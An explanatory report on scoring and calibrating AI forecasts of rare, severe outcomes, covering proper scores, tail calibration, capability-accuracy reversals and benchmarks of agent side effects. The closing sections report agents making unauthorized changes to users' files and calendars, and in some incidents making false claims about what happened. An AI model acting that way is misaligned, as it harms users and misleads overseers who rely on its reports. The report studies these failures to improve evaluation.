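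However, training data record outcomes, not their true probabilities. Nothing goes wrong in 99 of 100 migrations, and each of these slightly lowers the stated probability of data loss. Only the one migration that loses data raises it. If the training set happens to contain no such migration, both scores keep improving as the stated probability falls, and the simulator learns to predict that shortcuts are safe.

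### How many cases it takes

If an event has a small probability q, the chance that it never occurs in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n reaches 3/q. This is why the firm needed about 300 trials earlier for a 95% chance of seeing a loss that has a 1% probability. If the true risk is 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 comparable migrations for the same chance of noticing that a claim of zero risk is wrong. Those migrations also need to be independent, and 300 that all run the same script on similar databases may amount to only a few independent cases.

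One loss in 300 migrations would disprove a claim of zero risk, but it would be only weak evidence against a claim of 0.1%, because a true 0.1% risk would produce at least one loss 26% of the time. Two or more losses would be much stronger evidence, since they would occur only about 4% of the time if the risk were 0.1%, but 80% of the time if it were 1%. Estimating the risk takes more data than rejecting a bad claim about it. To estimate a 1% risk to within half its value in either direction, the firm needs about 15 losses, or roughly 1,500 migrations.

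Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss underestimates of rare outcomes even with unlimited data. Suppose half the forecasts in the bin from 0 to 10% are 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time, and the other half are 5% for events that happen 4.1% of the time. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 2.55%, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE. A separate bin for the 0.1% forecasts would reveal the gap but add little to the total. If that bin held a fifth of all forecasts, it would add 0.0018 to ECE, and the best model in Nel's test had an ECE of 0.120. To detect the error, an evaluator has to calculate the ratio of observed to forecast frequency for that bin alone, with enough cases in it.

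### When the forecast is a whole distribution

Data loss is a yes-or-no event, but for a quantity, such as the hours a database is down, a simulator can forecast a whole distribution. A stronger negative result applies to these forecasts. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper score, given the mild condition that expected scores are finite, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

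The proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution of outage lengths and F one with a heavier tail, meaning that very long outages are far more common in it. The forecast gives weight λ to F and weight 1 − λ to G. Its expected score then exceeds the best possible by at most

λ / (1 − λ) × D

where D is the penalty for forecasting G if F were true. As λ shrinks, the excess disappears. But however small λ is, F still determines how common the very longest outages are, because far enough out nearly all the probability comes from F. The forecast's score is almost perfect and its far tail is completely wrong.

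Asking for the tail property directly does not avoid the problem. Suppose outages in ordinary conditions never exceed four hours, but those after a rare hardware fault can last up to a week. If the fault is possible at all, the longest possible outage is a week. But an expected score changes gradually with the chance of the fault. So if "four hours" has a better expected score than "a week" when the fault is impossible, it still does when the fault is sufficiently unlikely. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function makes the true worst case the uniquely best answer in every such mixture. Under fairly weak conditions, asking for any finite number of additional figures does not help either. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) add in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several proper scores together does not solve the problem.

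The theorem concerns forecasts whose tails are too heavy, whereas an overconfident simulator has tails that are too light. The algebra gives a related bound for that case. If a disastrous regime has weight λ in the true distribution and the forecast leaves it out, the expected penalty is at most λ × D. The penalty for omitting a rare regime is therefore usually small. It can be large under scores such as the log score, because D can be infinite when the forecast assigns zero probability to outcomes that occur in that regime.

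Much less of this applies to yes-or-no events. The continuity argument still holds, since a nearly correct probability gets a nearly perfect score, as the Brier formula showed. But the whole distribution of a yes-or-no event is one probability, with no far tail beyond the data, and a strictly proper score will identify that probability with enough cases. Errors in the forecast probability of data loss are hard to detect because the penalty is small and many cases are needed, but detecting them is possible.

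Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, object that the mixing argument would apply equally to ordinary forecasts. Mixing a tiny amount λ of another distribution into a forecast can change its variance as much as one likes, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. They add that if the number of cases times λ is small, no method can distinguish the two forecasts from the data. This seems right, and it narrows what the mixing argument shows. A score can still test the stated chance of an outage longer than a day if such outages occur in the data, but it cannot verify what a simulator implies about outages longer than any on record. Brehmer and Strokorb similarly allow that scores can test high quantiles, and also conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction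 of outcomes, if the forecaster also states where that fraction begins.

### Scoring only the disasters

Scoring forecasters only on the disasters doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters getting lost in an average, because it can favor a forecaster who always exaggerates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this in a simulation with 10,000 cases. One forecaster used all the available information correctly. Another, the "extremist", used the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast of a quantity whose standard deviation was 1. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over only the cases where the outcome was in roughly the top 5%, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The ranking by log score, which evaluates full forecast distributions, reversed in the same way. When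 the available information predicted the outcomes well enough, the first forecaster also scored better on the extreme cases.

If people judge forecasters only after catastrophes, a forecaster does best by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They found a strange version of it in real forecasts of American inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with unusually high inflation, all four forecasting models appeared better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter. They also mention the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but a higher court later acquitted them.

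The dilemma applies fully to yes-or-no events. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier or log score by w whenever data loss occurs and leaves it alone otherwise. The forecast with the best expected score is then

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

which equals the true chance only if w = 1. It might seem natural to set w to 1,500, since that is how bad the loss is. With a true chance of 1%, the best forecast becomes 94%. If the evaluator scores only the migrations that lost data, it becomes 100%. A user who knows the weight can divide the stated odds by 1,500 and recover the 1%, but anyone who reads the 94% as a probability will never take a shortcut again.

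A test set made up entirely of past incidents has the same flaw. It can measure risk recall, the share of risky cases that a predictor flags, but a predictor that flags every case gets a perfect score. The evaluator also needs cases where nothing went wrong, chosen by the same rule.

That rule for choosing cases must not depend on the outcome, and in a competition it should not depend on the forecasts either. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical weather agency comparing two systems on heavy rain, defined as at least 20 mm. If a case counts whenever either system forecasts at least 20 mm, a system can forecast exactly 20 mm to include a case it is likely to win. If only one system's forecasts determine which cases count, that system can forecast 19.9 mm to avoid the comparison. For the firm, "all migrations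 without a backup" is a safe rule because someone can apply it before any forecast exists. Grouping by the stated probability is still useful for checking calibration, as long as moving forecasts between groups gives the simulator no advantage.

### Weighting thresholds and costs

An evaluator can legitimately emphasize severe outcomes by weighting thresholds fixed in advance. For outage length, each possible threshold (one hour, two hours and so on) gets a Brier score for the forecast that the outage will end by then. Adding these scores over all thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, a standard proper score for quantities. The evaluator can give weight only to thresholds above 24 hours, and the sum remains proper because each part is proper. A migration that finishes in an hour still counts, as a case where no outage passed 24 hours. In the simulation by Lerch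 and colleagues, the extremist again came last on a score of this kind, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the good forecaster.

This score has its own weakness when long outages are rare. If no outage in the sample passes 24 hours, the simulator that gave such outages the least probability scores best, and one that ruled them out scores perfectly. Lerch and colleagues show this with samples of 100 from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, their tests became less likely to favour the better forecast and more likely to favour one whose tail was too light. They conclude that weighted scores generally give tests little more statistical power than ordinary ones.

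In this example, data loss either happens or doesn't, so there are no outcome thresholds to weight, but the probability at which a user changes course can vary. Taggart interprets a family of scores as regret, meaning the loss from acting on the forecast instead of on perfect knowledge, averaged over users with different decision thresholds. The family includes squared error, of which the Brier score is a special case. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability p, suppose a user with threshold θ takes precautions if p exceeds θ. The user's loss is θ for an unnecessary precaution and 1 − θ for a missed event. Averaging evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives p²/2 if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)²/2 if it does, which is half the Brier score.

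This explains the weak penalty in another way. Fewer than 1% of these imaginary users have thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, and only they would act differently on the two forecasts. The firm is one of them, with a threshold of 0.46%. An evaluator who cares about the firm can use its actual costs:

- The simulator states more than 0.46% and no data are lost: 7, for an unnecessary backup.
- The simulator states less than 0.46% and data are lost: 1,503, for the missing backup.
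- Otherwise: 0.

If the true chance is 1%, a simulator that forecasts 1% has an expected cost of 0.99 × 7 = 6.93 per migration, while one that forecasts 0.1% has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,503 = 15.03. This score therefore penalizes the mistake by 8.1 units, which is the firm's expected loss from it. Unlike the Brier score multiplied by 1,500, this score is also proper, because the true probability always leads to the decision with the lowest expected cost.

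The score is not strictly proper, though, because forecasts of 0.5%, 1% and 94% all lead to a backup and score the same. Spreading the weight over thresholds from 0.1% to 5% separates the first two, but forecasts of 5% and 94% still score the same. The weights also suit only users with similar costs. If losing the data cost 150 instead of 1,500, the threshold would be 4.4%, and confusing 0.1% with 1% would be harmless because neither would lead to a backup. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recommend that the user of the forecasts choose the weights, since a forecaster could pick weights that favour its own forecasts.

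Giving rare events more weight in the score also doesn't help if the test data contain none. The next table gives the chance that a simulator that predicts 0.1% gets a better total score than one that predicts 1%, when the true probability is 1%.

| Migrations | Brier score | Log score | The firm's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 1% | 3% |

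The first two rows are identical because all three scores depend only on the number of losses. With 100 migrations, the worse simulator scores better if there are no losses, and with 300 it scores better if there are fewer than two. Cost weights help by keeping thousands of unrelated questions from hiding the error, but on the migrations alone they do no better than the plain log score.

Splitting a score by range of outcomes can reveal differences that a single average hides. In an example with synthetic data, Taggart compared two forecasting systems with very similar mean squared errors. He split the score into parts for values below and above 10, each of which still rewards honest forecasts. One system was significantly better in the lower range and the other in the upper. A firm worried about long outages, for example, would want the system that was better in the upper range, but the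 overall average gave no reason to prefer it.

### Checking the tail directly

An evaluator can also leave scores aside and check whether severe events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Allen and colleagues call this tail calibration and divide it into two parts. The first is the occurrence ratio:

number of events above the threshold / sum of the stated probabilities

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts were too low. Suppose three of 300 migrations lose data. If each forecast was 0.1%, the expected number of losses is 0.3, and the ratio of observed to expected losses is 10. If each forecast was 1%, the expected number is 3 and the ratio is 1. The 0.1% forecasts are too low by a factor of ten, but this error adds only 0.000081 to the Brier score. This part of the method works for yes-or-no events without change.

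The second part checks the forecast of severity, so it needs a quantity, such as the length of an outage. It compares the actual lengths of outages that last more than 24 hours with the lengths the forecast gave for outages over 24 hours. For example, half of these outages should end before the forecast's median for them. A simulator could be right that 1% of migrations cause more than a day of downtime, but badly wrong in expecting nearly all of those outages to end within two days.

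Allen and colleagues tested these checks on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They compared two statistical corrections that assumed different distribution shapes. The first had a CRPS about 1% better than the second, so it would have ranked slightly ahead in an ordinary comparison. But its tail was too light, and it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The second was much closer to calibrated in the tail, although its occurrence ratio at the highest threshold, 15 mm, narrowly failed a test at the 5% level.

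The raw forecasts in that study came from 51 runs of a weather model, and they gave zero probability to any rainfall above the wettest run's total. A consequence simulator has the same defect if it estimates a harm's probability as the share of rollouts in which the harm appears. With 51 rollouts, the smallest probability above zero it can give is about 2%.

A simulator can get a good occurrence ratio without being able to tell risky actions from safe ones. The calibrated simulator described earlier gives every database a 1% risk, although the half with an automatic copy have no risk and the half without one have a 2% risk. Its ratio is still 1. Allen and colleagues suggest dividing the cases by information that was available beforehand. Here the ratio would be 0 for the databases with a copy and 2 for those without, but each ratio would be calculated from only half the cases. Formal tests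 for tail calibration are still at an early stage. Choosing a threshold also involves a compromise, because with a higher threshold the cases counted are closer to true disasters, but there are fewer of them.

The ratio can also cover omissions if the evaluator lists possible harms from incident records and assigns a probability of zero to each one the simulator never mentions. If the simulator never mentions data loss, for example, a single data loss makes the ratio infinite. Harms missing from both the forecasts and the list are still not counted.

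## Do models give rare and severe outcomes too little probability?

A direct answer would require many forecasts that give severe events a probability of a few percent or less, and a record of how often those events happened. The studies below only come close to that. On public questions, one model gave too little probability to outcomes it considered unlikely. When models forecast quantities such as epidemic case counts, their upper estimates were usually too low, but the more capable models sometimes overshot enormously. Models role-playing as cybersecurity experts estimated a lower total risk than human experts did, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. None of these results shows how often a severe consequence of an action occurs when a model gives it a 1% chance.

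### Events with a stated chance of a few percent

The reliability table for Claude Opus 4.5 near the start contains a small test of low probabilities. On 36 questions, the model gave "yes" a chance below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. About two of them should have resolved "yes", but seven did. In the top row, the model gave "no" an average chance of 5.4% on 20 questions, so about one should have resolved "no", but six did. Across both groups, the unlikely outcome happened in 13 of 56 cases, compared with about three expected from a calibrated forecaster.

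That is far more than chance would explain if the questions were independent. But the test covers one model without access to news, and the unlikely outcomes were not specifically harms. The bins are also ten percentage points wide, so they can't show whether a stated 1% was further off than a stated 9%.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of forecasts, from a benchmark by the forecasting company FutureSearch with 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events between October and December 2025. The agents searched a frozen collection of web pages that contained nothing from after the forecast date. FutureSearch's best system, which combines several techniques such as averaging repeated runs, gave the events an average probability of 29.2%, and the company reports that 27.3% of them happened. So on average, this system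 did not give events too little probability.

Neither that average nor the reliability term of the Brier score is much help in judging the lowest forecasts. The reliability term was only 0.005 for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, but errors in small probabilities barely affect it. FutureSearch's published dataset includes the best system's probability and the outcome for each question, so anyone can count how often events given less than a 5% chance happened. That count would test forecasts of news events, not of the side effects of actions.

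### How CRPS treats an exaggerated tail

Yes-or-no questions leave out how bad an outcome gets. For a quantity, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) from the previous section takes this into account by adding up Brier scores over all thresholds. Written out, it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the stated probability that the quantity will be at most x, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The score has the same unit as the quantity, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error.

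CRPS penalizes leaving out a severe outcome very differently from exaggerating one. Suppose an infection has a 90% chance of leading to 100 cases and a 10% chance of leading to 1,000. The table compares the correct forecast with one that rules out the large outbreak and one that gives it the right probability but makes it a hundred times too big.

| Forecast | CRPS if 100 cases | CRPS if 1,000 cases | Expected CRPS | Expected Brier score for "more than 500 cases" |
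|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 1,000 cases | 9 | 729 | 81 | 0.09 |
| No chance of a large outbreak | 0 | 900 | 90 | 0.10 |
| 10% chance of 100,000 cases | 999 | 1,719 | 1,071 | 0.09 |

Leaving out the large outbreak raises the expected CRPS from 81 to 90, while exaggerating its size raises it to 1,071. The Brier score at a threshold of 500 cases does not penalize the exaggeration, because the forecast still gives the right probability of passing 500. A forecaster can therefore get a poor CRPS by expecting far too much harm, or a good one despite missing a rare harm.

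### Capable models and accelerating growth

In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger used CRPS to compare 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For each question, a model gave five quantiles, the values below which it put the outcome with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They connected these points with straight lines to get the whole distribution.

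The first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow and compete. Each model read a report of about 350 lines on a game in progress, then forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury, territory or number of technologies at seven later points. Because the games were simulated, the outcomes were available immediately, and no model could have read about them during training.

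The researchers measured how capability relates to accuracy with a rank correlation. It is +1 if the models' order by accuracy matches their order by capability, and −1 if it is exactly reversed. At the shortest horizon the correlation was +0.67, so better models forecast better. At the longest it was −0.42. The reversal appeared for quantities that can collapse. In 91% of games the treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak, and there the correlation was −0.46. For the number of technologies, which cannot fall, it was +0.22. (Of these separate results, only the one for the treasury was statistically significant.)

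To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The number of new infections each day is

β × S × I / N

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the transmission rate. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so each infection leads to more infections and the count grows faster and faster. Later an intervention cuts β by 30 to 70%, and the supply of susceptible people also runs down. The language models saw 60 days from the rising phase as plain numbers with no label and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In a control series the numbers grew along a straight line, dropped, and then resumed the same line.

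| Forecasts | Correlation between capability and accuracy by CRPS |
|---|---|
| Simulated game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Simulated game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line control | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 | −0.51 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.40 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

(The paper is inconsistent about the size of the correlation in the control, which it also gives as +0.52 and as approximately zero. None of these figures is a reversal.)

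The control also contained a sudden drop, so a break in a trend is not enough to produce the effect, and the trend has to accelerate as well. Extending an accelerating trend quickly leads to absurd figures. For example, 100 daily cases that double every week become more than 100 billion after 210 days.

The reversal also appeared in house prices for 19 American metropolitan areas and in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, but these samples are so small that the researchers treat them as showing only the direction of the effect. They chose the housing, hyperinflation and COVID-19 data because they knew the trend had broken, so these cases can't show how often models fail this way. The measles data are better in this respect because they cover every usable season in American states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, a total of 1,339 series. The researchers found no reversal for influenza, so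 the effect does not extend to every epidemic disease.

The correlation stayed negative when the researchers left out each developer's models in turn, though for measles it weakened to −0.20 without the three Mistral models. Among ten OpenAI models, the correlation in the game was −0.80. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, which Claude Opus 5 and others have since overtaken on FutureSearch's leaderboard.

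### Too many cases, or too few?

More capable models raised their upper quantiles to follow the growth they saw. Their lowest quantile was about as well calibrated as that of weaker models, so the study gives no sign that they were worse at allowing for low values. They also gave wider ranges. Their error was overcommitment to a trend, which differs from the overconfidence of giving ranges that are too narrow. It also isn't a general tendency to underestimate harm, because in an epidemic the error that grows with capability is predicting far too many cases.

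Another result in the same paper complicates this. Merrill and colleagues checked how often outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, which should happen 90% of the time. Averaged over all models, it happened 61% of the time at the longest horizon in the game and only 21% of the time for measles 16 weeks ahead. Measles counts therefore exceeded the 90th percentile 79% of the time, although the models gave this a 10% chance. Even the median was too low in nine cases out of ten.

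Most of these measles forecasts predicted too few cases. A hospital that prepared for the 90th percentile would usually have been short of beds. The more capable models were better calibrated in this respect because they set the upper quantile higher, closer to where it should have been. Capability correlated with calibration at +0.53 in the game and +0.54 for measles. The more capable models still had worse scores, probably because some of their forecasts were far too high. Five models had an average CRPS of more than 100,000 cases in the 20-week measles forecasts, while the three Mistral models scored around 400 at 16 weeks.

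The researchers instead attribute the poor scores to outcomes rarely reaching the upper tail, so that a high 90th percentile usually hurts the score more than it helps. This is hard to reconcile with their own count for measles, in which most outcomes exceeded the stated 90th percentile. A few forecasts that were far too high fit both results better, since they can make the average score terrible even when most forecasts are too low.

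A consequence simulator needs a different correction for each of these faults. If its 90th percentile is regularly too low, developers can adjust it by comparing past forecasts with outcomes. A forecast of billions of cases in a small population needs a check against what is physically possible. The study can't show how models treat rarer outcomes, because they weren't asked for any percentile above the 90th. A model with a good 90th percentile could still be badly wrong about the worst 1% of outcomes.

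The harmful end of the distribution also depends on the quantity being forecast. Harm comes from high case counts in an epidemic, but from a collapse in a treasury or a house price. A forecaster who assumes growth will continue and gives too little weight to a break in the trend will overstate the danger from an epidemic and understate the danger to a homeowner.

### The same forecasts under the Brier score

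When the researchers used the Brier score on yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better (correlation +0.45). The different questions might have caused this, so the researchers also derived probabilities from the five quantiles and scored those. For the quantities that can collapse, more capable models did better under the Brier score (+0.50) but worse under CRPS (−0.51) on the same forecasts.

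For measles, more capable models tended to have better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, which ranged from a level that 10% of outcomes stayed below to one that 90% stayed below. CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so their worse CRPS probably comes from thresholds above the highest one tested, where some models assigned probability to case counts that almost never occurred.

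Merrill and colleagues recommend CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at a range of high thresholds. Their results suggest that the Brier scores work only if the thresholds extend beyond nearly all observed outcomes. They are right that one Brier score per question misses this failure, but an evaluator who uses CRPS alone may miss a different one, because CRPS barely penalizes a forecaster who leaves out a rare disaster, as the outbreak example showed. Evaluators who use CRPS therefore also need to count how often outcomes exceed the stated quantiles.

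Some harms, such as the data loss in the database example, either happen or don't, so a model can't exaggerate their size. The favourable result, that capable models gave better probabilities of passing a given level, is more relevant to these harms. However, the researchers tested levels that were common enough to appear regularly in the data, and a data loss with a 1% chance of happening is rarer than that.

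### Knowing about a break and forecasting through it

The models made errors on hyperinflation even though they knew the history. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 countries and periods, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Yet naming the country and period in the forecasting prompt did not remove the reversal. In some forecasts, a model wrote that inflation might stabilize but then predicted that it would keep rising. Those forecasts predicted too much harm, but the same failure could also lead a simulator to give too little weight to a harm it mentions.

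In other tests, naming the subject removed the reversal for COVID-19 and weakened it for housing, measles and the artificial epidemics. On hyperinflation, an explicit hint that the trend might change made calibration worse. Most of the tests on numerical series ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting. That may not explain why the models did not use what they knew, because the long-range scores hardly changed when the researchers reran three of the strongest models with extended reasoning on some of the measles data.

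The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may contribute. The researchers compared base versions of Llama 3.1, which continue text, with "instruct" versions that Meta trained further to follow instructions. All of them continued the artificial epidemics as sequences of numbers. At 210 days, the instruct version's CRPS was at least ten times worse than the base version's on 41% of series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. This never happened on straight-line series without a break. The larger model's median CRPS worsened from about 680 to 23,000, and average scores were too large to be physically meaningful, since no simulated population exceeded one million. Nothing told the models that the numbers counted people, so the experiment measures how they extrapolate more than how well they understand epidemics. It also can't separate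 the effect of human feedback from that of the rest of Meta's additional training.

### Judging an event by its most extreme version

Forecasting agents can also underestimate an event's probability by focusing on its worst version. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes this error in agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. An agent considers the most dramatic way an event could occur, correctly explains why that is unlikely, and then assigns that low probability to the whole event, including its milder forms.

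In October 2025, FutureSearch asked an agent whether the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year. The agent put the probability at 15%. Its reasons included Venezuela's air defences, opposition in Congress, and troop levels too low for an invasion, most of which concern a major attack. On 24 December, a CIA drone struck an empty dock and killed nobody, which was enough to resolve the question as "yes".

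The agent gave a 7% probability that the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect any site in Iran outside the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter of 2025. It wrote about the collapse of cooperation over the bombed enrichment sites. But roughly thirteen other facilities had not been hit in the June 2025 attacks, and inspectors had been visiting some of them since August and continued to do so that quarter. The agent also gave 3% to direct negotiations between Israel and Lebanon, which it pictured as formal peace talks. Civilian representatives of the two governments then met at a United Nations base, and the question resolved "yes".

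The arithmetic error is easy to see if one divides an event into levels of severity that cannot occur together:

P(any loss) = P(partial loss) + P(total loss)

Suppose the shortcut in the database example has a 0.1% chance of destroying everything and a 0.9% chance of destroying only the last day's records. The chance of data loss is then 1%, but a simulator that accounts only for total destruction may report 0.1%. That estimate is correct for the worst case but underweights the harm because it leaves out the smaller loss. Asking for the probability of each level of loss separately would reveal the omission.

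These examples show that the error occurs, but not that it is common. FutureSearch found them among forecasts that had turned out badly, and acknowledges that the Venezuelan strike was surprising. Even if forecasts are sound, events given a 7% chance should happen about once in fourteen cases. To limit hindsight, Liptay and colleagues selected the Opus agent's worst forecasts in two ways, by score and by how far they fell behind the company's better system, which had made its forecasts without knowing the outcomes. Expert human forecasters reviewed the resulting 130 questions and found significant reasoning errors in 24, counting only errors that recurred in a second run. Concentrating on the extreme version was one of several types of error, and the paper does not count each type separately, so this error accounts for at most 24 of the 130 cases. Its frequency in the other 1,287 is unknown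 because nobody reviewed them.

Agents also relied on past frequencies after something had disrupted the process behind them. This error resembles the neglect of breaks in the growth forecasts. The Brazilian parliament had repeatedly scheduled a recycling and waste bill in 2025 without voting on it, and the agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing. It did not consider that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit and had a reason to pass the bill first. The better system considered this and answered 70%. The lower house approved the bill 12 days before the summit.

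However, the agent also erred by giving a dramatic outcome too much probability. It gave a 72% probability to a new nationwide strike by Nigerian university staff after the union's president had said there would be "no going back". The union negotiated an agreement, and no such strike took place.

Liptay and colleagues also asked a model to rank ten aspects of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each written explanation. Reasons why the forecast might prove wrong were among the top three in 38% of the better system's explanations, against 4 to 10% for agents built on Claude, Gemini and GPT models. Rare surprises were among the top three in 2.9% of the better system's explanations and less than 1% of the other agents'. This fits the idea that neglecting unlikely outcomes hurts accuracy, but the better system also had to follow a set structure in its explanations, and the others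 did not. FutureSearch says it does not know whether the extra attention caused the better forecasts.

### Model and expert estimates of cyber risk

For severe risks with little history, researchers can compare a model's estimates with those of human experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for attacks in which criminals or states use AI. They built nine scenarios and expressed the annual risk in each as, roughly,

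number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change these factors in one scenario. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure. The researchers also ran the same procedure with language models playing experts with different backgrounds.

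The models' estimates of probabilities closely followed the experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often significantly lower, as were their estimates of total risk. The gap grew as the researchers asked about AI systems able to solve harder benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues call the models' estimates "conservative", meaning that they predict a smaller increase in risk, but a lower estimate is not the cautious one for someone who has to prevent attacks.

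Because the factors are multiplied, moderate differences in each can produce a large difference in the total. If a model agreed with the experts on the probability of success but put each of the other three factors 30% lower, its total would be about a third of theirs (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Comparing only the probabilities would not reveal this difference.

The models' forecasts were also less uncertain than the experts', especially about more capable AI. A narrower range can greatly reduce the probability of extreme outcomes, even if both groups agree on the typical case. Suppose both forecasts have a median annual loss of $10 million. The experts' 90% range runs from $1 million to $100 million, and the model's runs from $3.2 million to $32 million, which is half as wide on a logarithmic scale. If both distributions are log-normal, a common assumption for losses, the probability of a loss above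 $100 million is 5% in the experts' forecast and 0.05% in the model's, a hundred times lower.

Nobody can yet say which estimates are better. Murray and colleagues could not check them against outcomes, since the questions partly concern AI systems more capable than those available at the time. The experts may have exaggerated the risk, and they differed widely in how sure they were of their own uncertainty. The researchers compared the models with experts on only one of the nine scenarios, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The study shows that the models gave lower estimates than the experts, but not that the models underestimate severe harm.

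Estimates can correlate highly with the correct values and still be biased. A model that put every risk at a tenth of its correct value would correlate perfectly with the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's and had a positive bias. The same caution applies to simulated experts. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) regarded them as a possible supplement to scarce human experts, and found it promising that in recent work their estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known values.

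## Do language models foresee the harmful side effects of actions?

Most forecasting tests specify an event and require only an estimate of its likelihood. To forecast a side effect, a consequence simulator first has to identify the event itself. For example, if someone tells a software agent to free up disk space, the simulator has to identify, unprompted, that one of the large folders holds the only copy of the payroll, then predict whether the agent's specific action would delete that folder. The same applies to actions that break, expose or injure something the task didn't mention.

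*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A user asks for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The user also specifies that running the script again should not append the same content twice. An agent meets this condition by emptying the source file after copying its contents. The merged file is correct, but the user never asked for the source file to be changed.

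*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed people's files. Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and made false claims about what had happened in 11%. People report incidents because something went wrong, so these figures can't show how often agents cause harm. They also can't show whether agents could have predicted the harm, because they only describe what agents noticed afterwards.

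### Where the right answers come from

To test foresight, an evaluator has to know what an action did or would have done. The main methods differ in what they can check:

| Method | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | Labels mark which steps of an agent's past run broke a safety rule | Covers only the actions that the agent took |
| Sandbox | A program tries the action on a copy of the environment and checks the result | Finds only the harms that the checks look for |
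| Emulated tools | A language model plays the part of the tools, and a model judges the result | The "truth" is a model's opinion |
| Synthetic causal model | Equations define a small artificial world, so the effect of every action can be calculated | Much simpler than a real system |

The best-known emulator is ToolEmu. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that ToolEmu replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions can surface without real consequences. This makes it easy to test many situations, but a harm that the imitating model does not predict never occurs in the test.

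### Completed tasks that cause damage

Several recent benchmarks count side effects directly. Chen and colleagues built VeriHarm-Bench from coding tasks that already had a test for correct completion. A language model made a small, harmless-looking change to each request and wrote a second test to detect one specific harm. The researchers kept a changed task only if an agent completed it and caused the harm. This produced 1,046 candidates, and they selected the 150 that other models rated highest for quality.

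They then tested four stronger agents that had not been used to build the benchmark. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but they completed 58.2% with the harm and only 37.0% without it. The share completed with harm ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6-Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8. Every task is one where a weaker agent had already caused exactly that damage, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. They do show that stronger models often repeat the weaker ones' mistakes.

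*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The tasks were not selected in this way, although each still contains a deliberate trap. Every task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized, and any other change counts as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting might cancel the whole recurring series. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

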